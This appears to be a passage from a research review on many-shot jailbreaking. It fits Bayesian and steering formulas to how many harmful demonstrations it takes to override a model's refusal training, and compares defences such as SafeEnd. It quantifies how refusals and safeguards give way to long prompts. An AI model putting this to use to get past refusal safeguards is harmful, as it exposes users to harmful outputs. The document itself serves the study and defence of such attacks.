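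Du and colleagues cite evidence against partial erasure in a language model. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO against toxic language left the components that promote such language in place, and that the model had learned many small offsets that bypassed them. Refusal training of this kind differs from filtering the pretraining data, which can keep a model from acquiring an ability.

Most of this evidence suggests that refusal training mainly suppresses harmful tasks, while also adding new refusal machinery and changing the tasks themselves to some extent. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the further training had made harmful behaviour less likely at the outset but no harder to bring out with demonstrations.

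## Examples as evidence against a trained prior

If refusal training mainly lowers the prior of a behaviour, the number of demonstrations needed to restore it should depend on how low the prior is and how much each demonstration raises the odds. Researchers have fitted formulas of this kind to language models. The fits are good on average but worst for some of the most important refusals.

### A law for two tasks

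Arora and colleagues derive their law from Xie and colleagues' account of a model that chooses among known tasks. The simplest version has two tasks, which for the model that declines to label reviews would be labelling and refusing. Their priors, ρ_label and ρ_refuse, add up to one. The per-example probabilities, P_label and P_refuse, are the probabilities of a demonstrated reply under each task. A reply such as "positive" is likely if the task is labelling and unlikely if it is refusing.

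Arora and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are independent once the task is fixed, and that all of them are equally informative. A prompt with n demonstrations then has a probability of P_label^n under labelling and P_refuse^n under refusing. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by its prior and divides by the total, so the posterior of labelling is

> ρ_label × P_label^n / (ρ_label × P_label^n + ρ_refuse × P_refuse^n)

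The prediction for the next reply is the average of what the two tasks predict, weighted by their posteriors. Multiplying each posterior by that task's per-example probability adds one to the exponents in the numerator:

> p(next reply) = (ρ_label × P_label^(n+1) + ρ_refuse × P_refuse^(n+1)) / (ρ_label × P_label^n + ρ_refuse × P_refuse^n)

Real demonstrations rarely amount to exactly one Bayesian update each, because a language model processes them token by token and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n with K × n, where K is an efficiency coefficient that they fit to the data. If K is 0.5, two demonstrations count as one update.

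The law is easier to read as odds. Dividing the posterior of labelling by the posterior of refusing removes the shared denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

> log-odds of labelling = ln(ρ_label / ρ_refuse) + n × K × ln(P_label / P_refuse)

Plotted against n, this is a straight line. The intercept is the logarithm of the prior odds, and the slope is K times the logarithm of the ratio between the per-example probabilities. Training that changed only the prior would lower the line without changing its slope.

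### How many demonstrations an override takes

Suppose that K is 1 and that each demonstration is three times as probable under labelling as under refusing. With a prior of 1 in 100, the odds start at 99 to 1 against labelling. They reach even at n = ln 99 / ln 3, or about 4 demonstrations. With a prior of 1 in a million, this crossover comes at about 13. The posterior probability of labelling develops as follows:

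| Demonstrations | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 45% | 0.008% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 35% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 98% |

Making the behaviour 10,000 times less likely at the start delays the crossover by only eight or nine demonstrations. With the lower prior, eight demonstrations seem to have almost no effect, but eight more are enough to end the refusals. Someone who tested only short prompts could easily conclude that the training was secure.

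The share of reviews the model labels at the crossover depends on the per-example probabilities and need not be half. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of a label starts at 31% with the higher prior, reaches 60% at the crossover and levels off at 90%. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the crossover comes at the same point, but the curve levels off at 60%. These probabilities are fixed in the law, so more demonstrations cannot raise the ceiling. If refusal training had partly erased the model's ability to judge reviews, the ceiling would be lower. If the model were learning the task from the prompt, the ceiling would rise as demonstrations were added, so the law in this form describes recognition.

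A ratio of three is also fairly low for a refusal. A model that refuses consistently might have a P_refuse of 0.001. If P_label is 0.9, one labelled review multiplies the odds by 900, which is enough to overturn a prior of 1 in 100. The more consistently a model refuses, the stronger the evidence from each exception. Real models usually need many more demonstrations than this, and the fitted law accounts for the difference with a small K. With a K of 0.05, each review multiplies the odds by only 1.4, and the crossover comes at the fourteenth review.

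If a task's prior is exactly zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, because zero times any factor is zero. This would be true of a task that the model never acquired or that training had removed completely. A language model gives every possible reply some tiny probability, but that does not mean it can select the corresponding task. If instead the slope is zero, because K is zero or because the demonstrations are equally probable under both tasks, the odds stay at their prior value, and the model would keep refusing however long the prompt. But if K were zero for every task, the model would have lost in-context learning altogether.

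### What fine-tuning changed in small networks

To check whether the fitted numbers measured what they were supposed to, Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on tasks they had chosen. They used artificial text of the kind Xie and colleagues had used, with each of five programs serving as one task. All five were equally common in pretraining, so each had a true prior of one fifth. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, and K was higher when the demonstrations were longer and so contained more information.

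They then fine-tuned the networks on text from only one of the programs. The amount of text ranged from 1% to 100% of that in five passes through the pretraining data. The fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured program once fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher in larger networks. The programs' per-example probabilities also changed with enough fine-tuning, but after about the same amount in networks of every size. Heavier fine-tuning therefore also affected how well the networks could do the disfavoured tasks.

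Arora and colleagues gave each network roughly the same total computation in pretraining. When they instead gave each network the same number of training steps, the small ones remained undertrained, which exaggerated the effect of size.

DPO instead lowered the per-example probabilities of all five programs, including the favoured one, even though the preferred continuations came from that program and the rejected ones from the other four. Arora and colleagues attribute this to DPO's objective, under which the probabilities of both continuations can fall, as long as the rejected one's falls faster.

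The law also became less accurate after fine-tuning, the kind of training it was meant to explain. Its typical error rose from 2.8% of the average probability in the pretrained networks to 7.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5% after DPO. The experiment also only loosely imitates refusal training, since the networks learned to favour one kind of text over others and never learned a separate reply for declining.

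### A base model and its instruction-tuned version

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version on six tasks in ordinary language: a true-or-false quiz, a logic test, three questionnaires about unpleasant personality traits, and a set of harmful requests. The fitted priors of the unsafe behaviours were lower in the tuned model, but with enough demonstrations the posteriors levelled off in both models. They suggest that instruction tuning may have left the model's knowledge of the tasks unchanged because it used far less computation than pretraining.

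The other fitted parameters do not divide so neatly:

| Test | K, base | K, tuned | Per-example probability, base | Per-example probability, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Personality questionnaires | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| True-or-false quiz | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

If only the prior had changed, K and the per-example probabilities would be about the same in both models. K fell by more than half on the questionnaires, but it also fell on the harmless quiz, so the drop alone doesn't show that the tuned model resists demonstrations. The slope depends on both K and the ratio between the per-example probabilities. The tuned model was surer of the demonstrated answers on both the questionnaires and the quiz, which could have widened the ratio and made up for the lower K.

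On the harmful requests, each demonstration had a larger effect after tuning, but the ceiling fell from 0.85 to 0.39. Partial erasure would lower the ceiling. The scoring method could also explain the drop, because Arora and colleagues scored only the probability that an answer opened with one particular phrase. A tuned model that complied in different words would score low.

The fit was also poor on the harmful requests. Across the seven instruction-tuned models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the typical error on the questionnaires was at most 11% of the average probability. On the harmful requests, it was 19% for Llama 3.1 8B and more than 100% for a small Gemma model. With errors this large, the individual fitted parameters may not mean much. The comparison between base and tuned versions also covers only one pair of models.

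*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) also found that standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning moved the intercept but not the slope, although later training has changed the slope too.

### Steering as a shift in the prior

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by activation steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state, as in the experiments on refusal directions. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes the prior of a behaviour, while demonstrations supply evidence for it. Their formula adds the two effects together:

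> log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations, b is the log prior odds, m is the steering strength, and a is the shift in log-odds per unit of steering. The last term is the evidence from the demonstrations, where γ sets its size and α sets how quickly additional demonstrations lose their effect.

Bigelow and colleagues began by assuming that evidence grows linearly with the number of demonstrations, N, as in Arora and colleagues' law. Each demonstration that contradicts a behaviour lowers the behaviour's log-likelihood by a fixed amount, so ten consistent demonstrations count ten times as much as one. But earlier measurements had found slower growth in long prompts, so Bigelow and colleagues multiplied the evidence by a discount of N^(−α), which leaves the growth linear when α is zero. With an α of 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so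 the first demonstration adds γ to the log-odds and the hundredth adds only about a twentieth of that.

The steering term follows from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its hidden state. If the log-odds of the concept rise in proportion to how far the hidden state extends along that direction, adding m copies of the direction adds m times a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains. Because this shift does not depend on the evidence, it plays the same role in the formula as a prior. The formula does not establish that steering acts on a prior inside the model, however, because steering that imitated a fixed amount of additional evidence would produce the same result.

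Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at the crossover:

> N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Take an α of 0.5 and a γ of 1. Without steering, N* is the square of b, which comes to about 21 demonstrations for a prior of 1 in 100 and about 191 for 1 in a million. The priors are the same as in the earlier example, where the crossovers came at 4 and 13. Because later demonstrations count for less, a low prior now provides much more protection. Steering that moves the log-odds by 2, and so changes the odds by a factor of 7.4, has these effects:

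| Prior | Steering against the behaviour | No steering | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 43 | 21 | 7 |
| 1 in a million | 250 | 191 | 140 |

The same steering replaces 14 demonstrations in the first row and 51 in the second, where each demonstration adds less. Enough demonstrations will overcome any prior above zero, as long as γ is also above zero. If the prior is zero, b is minus infinity and no finite number of demonstrations is enough. If γ is zero, demonstrations have no effect and only steering could change the outcome.

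Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using five sets of yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Three sets described harmful personality traits and two described nihilistic views, all of which post-training tends to suppress. The answer matching the trait or view was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so the model could not succeed by always answering "yes". Every demonstration gave the matching answer. They used up to 128 demonstrations and 33 steering strengths, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences for each combination.

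As demonstrations accumulated, the probability of a matching answer followed an S-shaped curve, and steering moved the curve left or right. The formula was repeatedly fitted to nine tenths of the steering strengths and used to predict results for the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossovers. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, except that the crossover correlation for Qwen was lower, at 0.91. Llama 3.1 70B also followed the formula, but it needed only a few demonstrations to take on the traits.

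The prior seems to matter in the way the formula requires. For traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, the fit was still reasonable, with a correlation of 0.87.

These correlations are impressive, but they don't test predictions for prompts longer than those in the fitted data. The held-out data used different steering strengths but covered the same range of prompt lengths. Predicting the effect of a strength between two others is easier than predicting the effect of 1,000 demonstrations from the effect of 100. Correlation also doesn't measure constant errors, so predictions that were always exactly ten points too low would still give a correlation of 1.

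The formula failed under strong steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, it held for steering strengths up to about 3 on the harmful traits and 1.5 on the nihilistic ones. Beyond that, answers drifted towards 50%, even in prompts with many demonstrations. A larger shift in the prior should have pushed them towards 0% or 100%, so strong steering apparently disrupts the model instead of shifting its prior further. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

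In another test, the model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations permuted the meanings of the three labels. Bigelow and colleagues built the steering vector from the contrast between ordinary and permuted labelling. The formula again predicted held-out probabilities well, with a correlation of 0.96, although the model needed many more demonstrations than it did for the personality traits.

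This success makes it hard to use the formula as evidence for recognition. The model could presumably already answer as a narcissist would, but permuted labels are a standard test of whether a model can learn a new mapping. The formula fits both, either because the model treats permuted labelling as a familiar task with a very low prior, or because learning a mapping happens to produce a curve of the same shape.

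### A bound on how much text it takes

Fitted curves describe particular models at particular prompt lengths. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a more general result about when a prompt can overcome a low prior. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture:

> P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

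Here w is the weight of an ill-behaved component before any prompt, and so corresponds to a prior. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The theorem covers any behaviour that meets the following conditions:

- The weight w is above zero.
- After every possible prompt, the average score of the ill-behaved component is at most some negative number g.
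- In text typical of the ill-behaved component, each further sentence favours that component over the other by more than β on average, measured in log-probability. This has to hold however long the text already is.

Under these conditions, for any margin ε, some prompt brings the average score of the whole model below g + ε. Its length in sentences is

> (1/β) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The reasoning is similar to that of the two-task law. Because the average advantage over n sentences exceeds β × n, at least one text of that length has an advantage at least as large as that average. Reading it multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by more than e^(β×n), which outweighs any fixed prior for large enough n. For comparison with the earlier example, if β is ln 3, so that each sentence favours the ill-behaved component by 3 to 1, and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 8 sentences for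 a weight of 1 in 100 and 16 for 1 in a million. These are more than the 4 and 13 demonstrations at the crossover because the theorem requires the ill-behaved component to dominate almost completely.

Assuming a mixture is a weak assumption, because any distribution over text can be split into two parts in many ways, for instance by the source of the training data. The other conditions are more demanding: a component must stay ill-behaved after every prompt, and its text must stay distinguishable from the rest at every length. Wolf and colleagues show that theLAST condition can be weakened to let the advantage per sentence shrink towards zero as a power of the length. The evidence from each example in Bigelow and colleagues' formula shrinks in a similar way, but the total still grows without limit.

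If the evidence from each demonstration shrank faster, the conclusion might not hold. Suppose the first demonstration added 1 to the log-odds and each later one added half as much as the one before. The total would never exceed 2, so the odds could never rise by more than a factor of 7.4, and a prior probability of 1 in 100 would stay below 7 in 100 however long the prompt was. Measurements that stop at 128 demonstrations can't rule this out.

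The theorem also concerns the most effective prompt of a given length, which may look nothing like a list of demonstrations. An ordinary set of labelled reviews might have to be much longer, or might never work. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour one sentence at a time, so a bad first sentence counts even if the rest of the answer would be harmless. Real prompts also have a maximum length, which could protect a model whose prior is low enough.

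The same work has related theorems for a few common safeguards. Choosing the best-behaved of several sampled answers lengthens the required prompt only by the logarithm of their number, divided by β. In the example above, choosing among 100 answers would add about four sentences. A fixed text at the start of the prompt that encourages good behaviour adds to the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also become part of the prompt and count as evidence for the well-behaved component. An early refusal can therefore make later refusals more likely. A single prompt containing only compliant demonstrations would avoid this effect.

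A low weight does not guarantee a long prompt, because the required length also depends on β. Wolf and colleagues suggest that RLHF may lower the weight of unwanted behaviour while making it easier to distinguish from the rest. In rough estimates for two behaviours, β was about five times as large in a model trained with RLHF as in one that was only pretrained. If that is right, the training could shorten the required prompt. Reducing the weight from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million triples ln(1/w), but a fivefold increase in β would more than cancel this.

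The idea remains a conjecture. Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so the estimates used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. A larger β should also make the slope steeper, but standard training seems to leave it about the same.

### Whether the models follow Bayes' rule

A curve derived from Bayes' rule can fit a model's behavior even if the model does not use Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues compared their law with three alternatives: a power law, a power law with limits at both ends, and a logistic curve. None of these requires the model to have priors or tasks. Across the seven instruction-tuned models, all four curves had typical errors between 16.0% and 16.8% of the average probability, and the logistic curve fit slightly better than the others. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

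The Bayesian law was better at predicting performance on long prompts from performance on short ones, at least in the small networks. Fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law and more for the other two laws. This advantage disappeared when the fit included the first 10%. It also depended on a simplification that gives each task one per-example probability for its own text and one for the text of all the other tasks. Without the simplification, the law had 31 adjustable numbers instead of 16, and its error rose to 18.2%. Arora and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

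Falling error is not strong evidence that a model follows Bayes' rule either. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error of in-context learning into the Bayes gap, which is how far a model falls short of an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the posterior variance, which is the ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty about the task. The variance shrinks as the prompt grows, regardless of the model. A model could therefore improve steadily with more demonstrations and still have a substantial Bayes gap.

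More direct tests look for properties that any Bayesian learner must have. One is the martingale property. Suppose a model has read a series of coin flips and gives heads a 60% chance on the next one. If it generates that flip itself and adds it to the prompt, its estimate for the following flip may go up or down, but it should still average 60% over many repetitions, because a learner cannot gain information from its own guesses. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues tested this property in 2024 on simple synthetic data and found that language models violated it.

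The violations are compatible with claims that transformers can do Bayesian inference. As *Position* (2026) explains, researchers who train a transformer on artificial data know the right posterior and can check whether the network tracks it. A model pretrained on ordinary text is not guaranteed to track the right posterior.

How far language models depart from Bayes' rule also varies with the model and the length of the interaction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared changes in models' probabilities with those Bayes' theorem required, and found closer agreement in larger and more capable models. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that agreement deteriorates over long interactions. For beliefs read from the models' internal states, agreement fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of simple games and by the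 third turn of more complicated ones. Playing a game is quite different from reading demonstrations, but a similar decline would matter most in the long prompts needed to override a strong refusal.

Newer models can apply Bayes' rule well if they write out their reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a set of invented protein classes with a prior for each, the exact probabilities of various experimental results, and then the results themselves. Without written reasoning, the models' stated probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too high or too low a probability. With reasoning switched on, they came close to the exact answer.

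That ability is weak evidence about overrides, because a model that writes out Bayes' rule is doing arithmetic. Arora and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues both measured the probabilities of replies that the models gave without written reasoning, which is closer to the condition in which the explicit updates went wrong.

Averaging may partly explain why the curves fit anyway. Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula described averages over many prompts better than single prompts. Filbry and colleagues cite a similar result by Chlon and colleagues, that language models are Bayesian on average over different orderings of a prompt but not for any particular ordering. Averaging would largely cancel out errors that depend on the order or choice of demonstrations. An average crossover of 21 could come from some prompts that succeed after 5 demonstrations and others that still fail after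 60, so it would be unsafe to treat 21 as the number of demonstrations a refusal can withstand.

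## How examples move a model's internal state

The Bayesian formulas describe how often a model complies after a given number of demonstrations, but several different internal changes could produce the same compliance rates. Researchers have proposed two. One is that demonstrations act like a round of fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt. This is closer to task learning, because each demonstration trains the model a little further. The other is that demonstrations return the model to something like its state before fine-tuning, which is closer to task recognition because the model recovers something it already had.

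### The drift of a single request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, put increasing numbers of harmful demonstrations before a harmful request that a model refuses without them, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. For comparison, they also recorded hidden states for harmful and benign requests without demonstrations. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to make a two-dimensional map in which these harmful requests fell in one region and the benign ones in another.

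In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the request lay in the harmful region after one demonstration, moved progressively closer to the benign side after 2, 4 and 8, and was on the benign side after 16. Chen and colleagues call this drift nearly linear. But the number of demonstrations doubled at each step, so equal distances on the map would mean that each additional demonstration moved the state less than the one before.

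The map's axis could stand for either harmfulness or refusal, because the model refuses most harmful requests that come without demonstrations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the end of the prompt, where Chen and colleagues took their measurements, mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. The drift may therefore show only that the model is becoming readier to comply, which is already clear from its answers. Some of the drift could also come from the prompt's length and format, and testing equally long lists of harmless demonstrations would show how much.

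### Whether demonstrations act as gradient steps

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit harmful fine-tuning. They write the hidden state for a request x as

> Z*(x; θ) = Z(x; θ − (η/N) × Σ ∇Lᵢ)

Here Z(x; θ) is the hidden state in a model with weights θ, N is the number of demonstrations, and η is the size of the step. Lᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of the answer in demonstration i, and ∇Lᵢ is its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises Lᵢ fastest. If the step is small, the resulting shift in the hidden state is approximately

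> Z*(x; θ) − Z(x; θ) ≈ −(η/N) × Σ ∇Z(x; θ) · ∇Lᵢ

The approximation is sound and would hold for any smooth network, but Z* is used for two different states. The first formula defines it as the hidden state after a gradient step on the demonstrations, while Chen and colleagues also use it for the hidden state after the model has read the demonstrations in its prompt. The derivation therefore assumes that these two states are the same, which is what they set out to prove. The formula also doesn't describe how attention processes a demonstration.

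The formula comes from *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026), which doesn't need this assumption. *COLD-Steer* calculates real gradients from a few examples, or approximates them, and adds the resulting shift to the model's hidden state to steer its behaviour. Its success suggests that such a shift can change what a model does, but it doesn't show that a model produces the shift by itself when it reads the same examples.

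Chen and colleagues also rely on Dherin and colleagues' proof that prompts are equivalent to weight changes, but that equivalence holds for any prompt, so it can't support their claim. The two gradients also differ, because the one in fine-tuning depends on how improbable the demonstrated answers are, while the one in the proof depends on how much each additional token changes the output of attention. Dherin and colleagues did find that the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions, but their network was trained on linear regression. They also point out that the equivalent weight change differs for every query, while fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

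Even if the equivalence holds, the formula doesn't predict the drift, because it divides by N and so averages over the demonstrations. If the gradient from each demonstration would move the request 0.1 units towards the benign side, sixteen such shifts would add up to 1.6, but their average would still be 0.1. More demonstrations would make the average less noisy, but not larger. Chen and colleagues' formula for ordinary fine-tuning uses a sum instead, which does grow. But the approximation only works for small steps, and a sum of many similar gradients soon becomes a large one.

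### One refusal at the end of the prompt

If harmful demonstrations push the hidden state one way, a demonstration of refusing might push it back. Chen and colleagues built a defence called SafeEnd on this idea. It appends a harmful request and a short refusal after the user's request, using the same pair for every model and attack.

They tested SafeEnd on two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and an automated classifier judged the answers. These are the shares of requests that drew a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in a comparison they describe as using 32 harmful demonstrations:

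| Defence | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten safety examples in the prompt | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Ranking of several candidate answers | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| Safety fine-tuning (MTSA) | 28.0% | 32.0% |
| Safety fine-tuning (MUSE) | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| One refusal at the start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| One refusal in the middle | 42.5% | 51.2% |
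| One refusal at the end (SafeEnd) | 4.2% | 4.5% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older commercial models, were already harder to override. SafeEnd lowered attack success rates on HarmBench from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also reduced the success rates of two attacks that work gradually over a conversation to 0.0% in all four models.

The undefended rates reported for 32 demonstrations may be too high. In a separate test of longer prompts, Chen and colleagues report that Llama's rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. Qwen's rate in that test was 22.0% with 32 demonstrations and 39.5% with 256, but the main comparison lists 39.5% for 32. With SafeEnd, Qwen's rate was 3.5%, a large improvement over either 22.0% or 39.5%.

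The extra text impaired ordinary use only slightly. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems went from 78.1% to 77.8%. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, Llama's refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, whereas MUSE raised them to 28.0%. The largest relative increase was in Qwen, whose refusals of everyday questions in another test rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to each answer.

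So the defence appears to work, but the appended refusal can't shift the hidden state of the user's request back towards the harmful region, as Chen and colleagues claim it does. In a left-to-right model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states at the user's request are the same whether or not a refusal follows. The refusal can only affect later positions, including the last one, where the model's answer begins.

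The model seems to take the pair of request and refusal as an example of how to treat harmful requests, and still to tell which requests are harmful. A simpler explanation is that it keeps refusing because it starts its answer straight after reading a refusal. Qi and colleagues showed that the opening of an answer strongly determines the rest, and a refusal just before the answer might have a similar influence. But in that case the model should also refuse mathematics problems, and it doesn't.

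To explain how one refusal can outweigh dozens of harmful demonstrations, Chen and colleagues argue that refusals produce unusually large and concentrated gradients. They cite *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning on a single safety example restored refusals in models that harmful fine-tuning had corrupted. That experiment changed the weights, so its result applies to prompts only if reading a demonstration is equivalent to fine-tuning on it.

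The gradients may even favour compliance over refusal. Training has the largest effect on answers to which the model assigns a low probability. If a model refuses with probability 99% and complies with probability 1%, a demonstrated refusal changes the log-odds in proportion to 0.01 and a demonstrated compliance in proportion to 0.99. With the original weights, which the formula uses, each harmful demonstration should therefore have about 99 times the effect of the refusal, unless the rest of the network compensates.

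### Whether the order of the evidence matters

In the formulas of Arora and colleagues and of Bigelow and colleagues, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference. A refusal could count for more than a harmful demonstration, but its weight wouldn't depend on its position. SafeEnd's refusal lowered the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench by 5.5 points at the start of the prompt, 21 in the middle and 59.3 at the end. Ten safety examples inserted into the prompt had less effect than one at the end. These results don't fit an account that ignores where the evidence appears.

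These results don't isolate the effect of order. The refusal comes before the user's request when it is at the start or in the middle, but putting it at the end also means that the user's request is no longer the last one in the prompt. Placing the refusal immediately before the request would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues did not test that position.

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) varied only the order of the demonstrations and always put the request last. Their prompts contained 32 harmful demonstrations and 32 harmless ones, all with helpful answers. Compliance with a new harmful request was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last. Moving them to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 points in Gemma 4 31B, 19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 in OLMo 3.1 32B. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, resisted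 the demonstrations in any order. Recency therefore matters, but these effects are much smaller than the 59 points for SafeEnd, so placing the refusal after the request probably has an effect beyond recency.

A Bayesian account can allow for the order of examples by giving older evidence less weight. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 flips of a coin whose bias changed halfway through. The models' predictions fitted Bayes' rule best if each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier evidence by a discount factor γ. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version, where 1 would mean that old evidence kept its full weight.

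The weights of all earlier flips add up to at most γ/(1 − γ) times the weight of the latest one. This limit is about 7.4 for the base model and 0.87 for the tuned one, so in the tuned model a single new flip could outweigh all the earlier ones combined. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found similar discounting with dice and with numbers drawn around a shifting average, with stronger discounting in instruction-tuned models. In the coin experiment, however, Mistral 7B discounted less after tuning.

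Such steep discounting would explain why one late refusal can outweigh 32 harmful demonstrations, but it would also mean that most of those demonstrations have almost no effect. With a factor of 0.47, four demonstrations have 95% of the weight that an unlimited number would have. The prior would fade at the same rate, so even a very strong initial tendency to refuse should give way after a handful of demonstrations. In fact, overrides keep becoming more common over dozens of demonstrations, and in some models over hundreds.

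Demonstrations also seem to lose influence with distance far more slowly than this. When Dai and Patel put harmless demonstrations before a fixed number of harmful ones, Llama 3.1 8B complied less often, even though at least eight harmful demonstrations stood between the harmless ones and the request. At a factor of 0.47, the nearest harmless demonstration would have had only 0.2% of the weight of the last harmful one. The refusal in the middle of Chen and colleagues' prompts should likewise have had almost no effect. Coin flips may be a poor guide here, because forgetting is useful when a coin's bias can change.

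The harmless demonstrations lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma, had no clear effect in OLMo, and raised it very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. The drop in Llama and Gemma is consistent with the averaging in Chen and colleagues' formula, because harmless examples with small gradients would dilute the harmful ones in a mixed prompt. But the averaging doesn't explain why purely harmful prompts become more effective as they get longer.

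### A return to the state before fine-tuning

The second reading comes from *Representational de-collapse*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper. In a simple task, demonstrations gradually overwrote what models had learned in supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had collapsed the models' representations along the task's labels. In a model fine-tuned to label reviews, for instance, praise for the acting and praise for the music might end up with nearly the same hidden state, because both count as "positive". Demonstrations reversed this collapse, restoring richer representations similar to those before fine-tuning. The overwriting happened more readily in larger models.

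This fits poorly with the idea that demonstrations work like further fine-tuning, which should collapse the representations again, this time along the new labels. In the number task of Confavreux and colleagues, fine-tuning caused such a collapse but demonstrations did not. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, caused a weaker collapse, but the result still looked much more like full fine-tuning than like in-context learning. Confavreux and colleagues concluded that their models were probably drawing on priors from pretraining, and not literally running gradient descent.

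Two other comparisons also found that in-context learning and fine-tuning change a model's internal state differently. *IA2* reports distinct activation patterns for the two methods. In 2024, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* had already found very different internal structures when models solved the same question-answering task by each method.

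The recovery also suggests that the fine-tuning suppressed the old distinctions between inputs without erasing them. The weights stay fixed while the model processes its prompt, so demonstrations about other inputs can only bring back distinctions the network can still compute.

However, the richer representations may not be the ones the model had before fine-tuning. Confavreux and colleagues found that demonstrations are also associated with rich representations in models not fine-tuned on the task. The fine-tuned model might therefore reach a new state that is as varied as the old one. The effect of size is also ambiguous, because larger models were also better at following reversed and arbitrary labels, which is usually taken as a sign of task learning.

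A pure return also wouldn't account for what models pick up from the prompt. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same neutral phrase, and Llama 3.1 8B copied it in 86.9% of its refusals, so the demonstrations shaped its replies even when it refused. Gemma 4 31B almost never copied a demonstrated opening when it refused. Refusing seems to replace the whole reply in Gemma, while in Llama the format is partly separate from the decision to refuse.

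Findings from a simple labelling task may not carry over to safety refusals. Du and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning adds a refusal mechanism that the base model lacks. To return such a model to its earlier state, demonstrations would have to switch that mechanism off as well as revive the old behaviour.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

The most direct test would compare three hidden states for the same request. The first comes from a refusal-trained model that has read a set of demonstrations. The second comes from its base model with the same prompt, because a long prompt changes any model's hidden state. The third comes from the refusal-trained model after fine-tuning on those demonstrations, with none in the prompt. If demonstrations return the model to its state before refusal training, the first hidden state should be closer to the base model's. If they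 act as a temporary update, it should be closer to the fine-tuned model's.

The choice of task matters because the base model and the newly fine-tuned one could be hard to tell apart. Jain and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning quickly revives a suppressed ability, so both models might label reviews in much the same way. Reversing the labels would help, because fine-tuning on the relabeled reviews should sort their hidden states into two tight clusters, one for each label, while a base model that reads the same reviews in its prompt should keep those states more distinct from one another.

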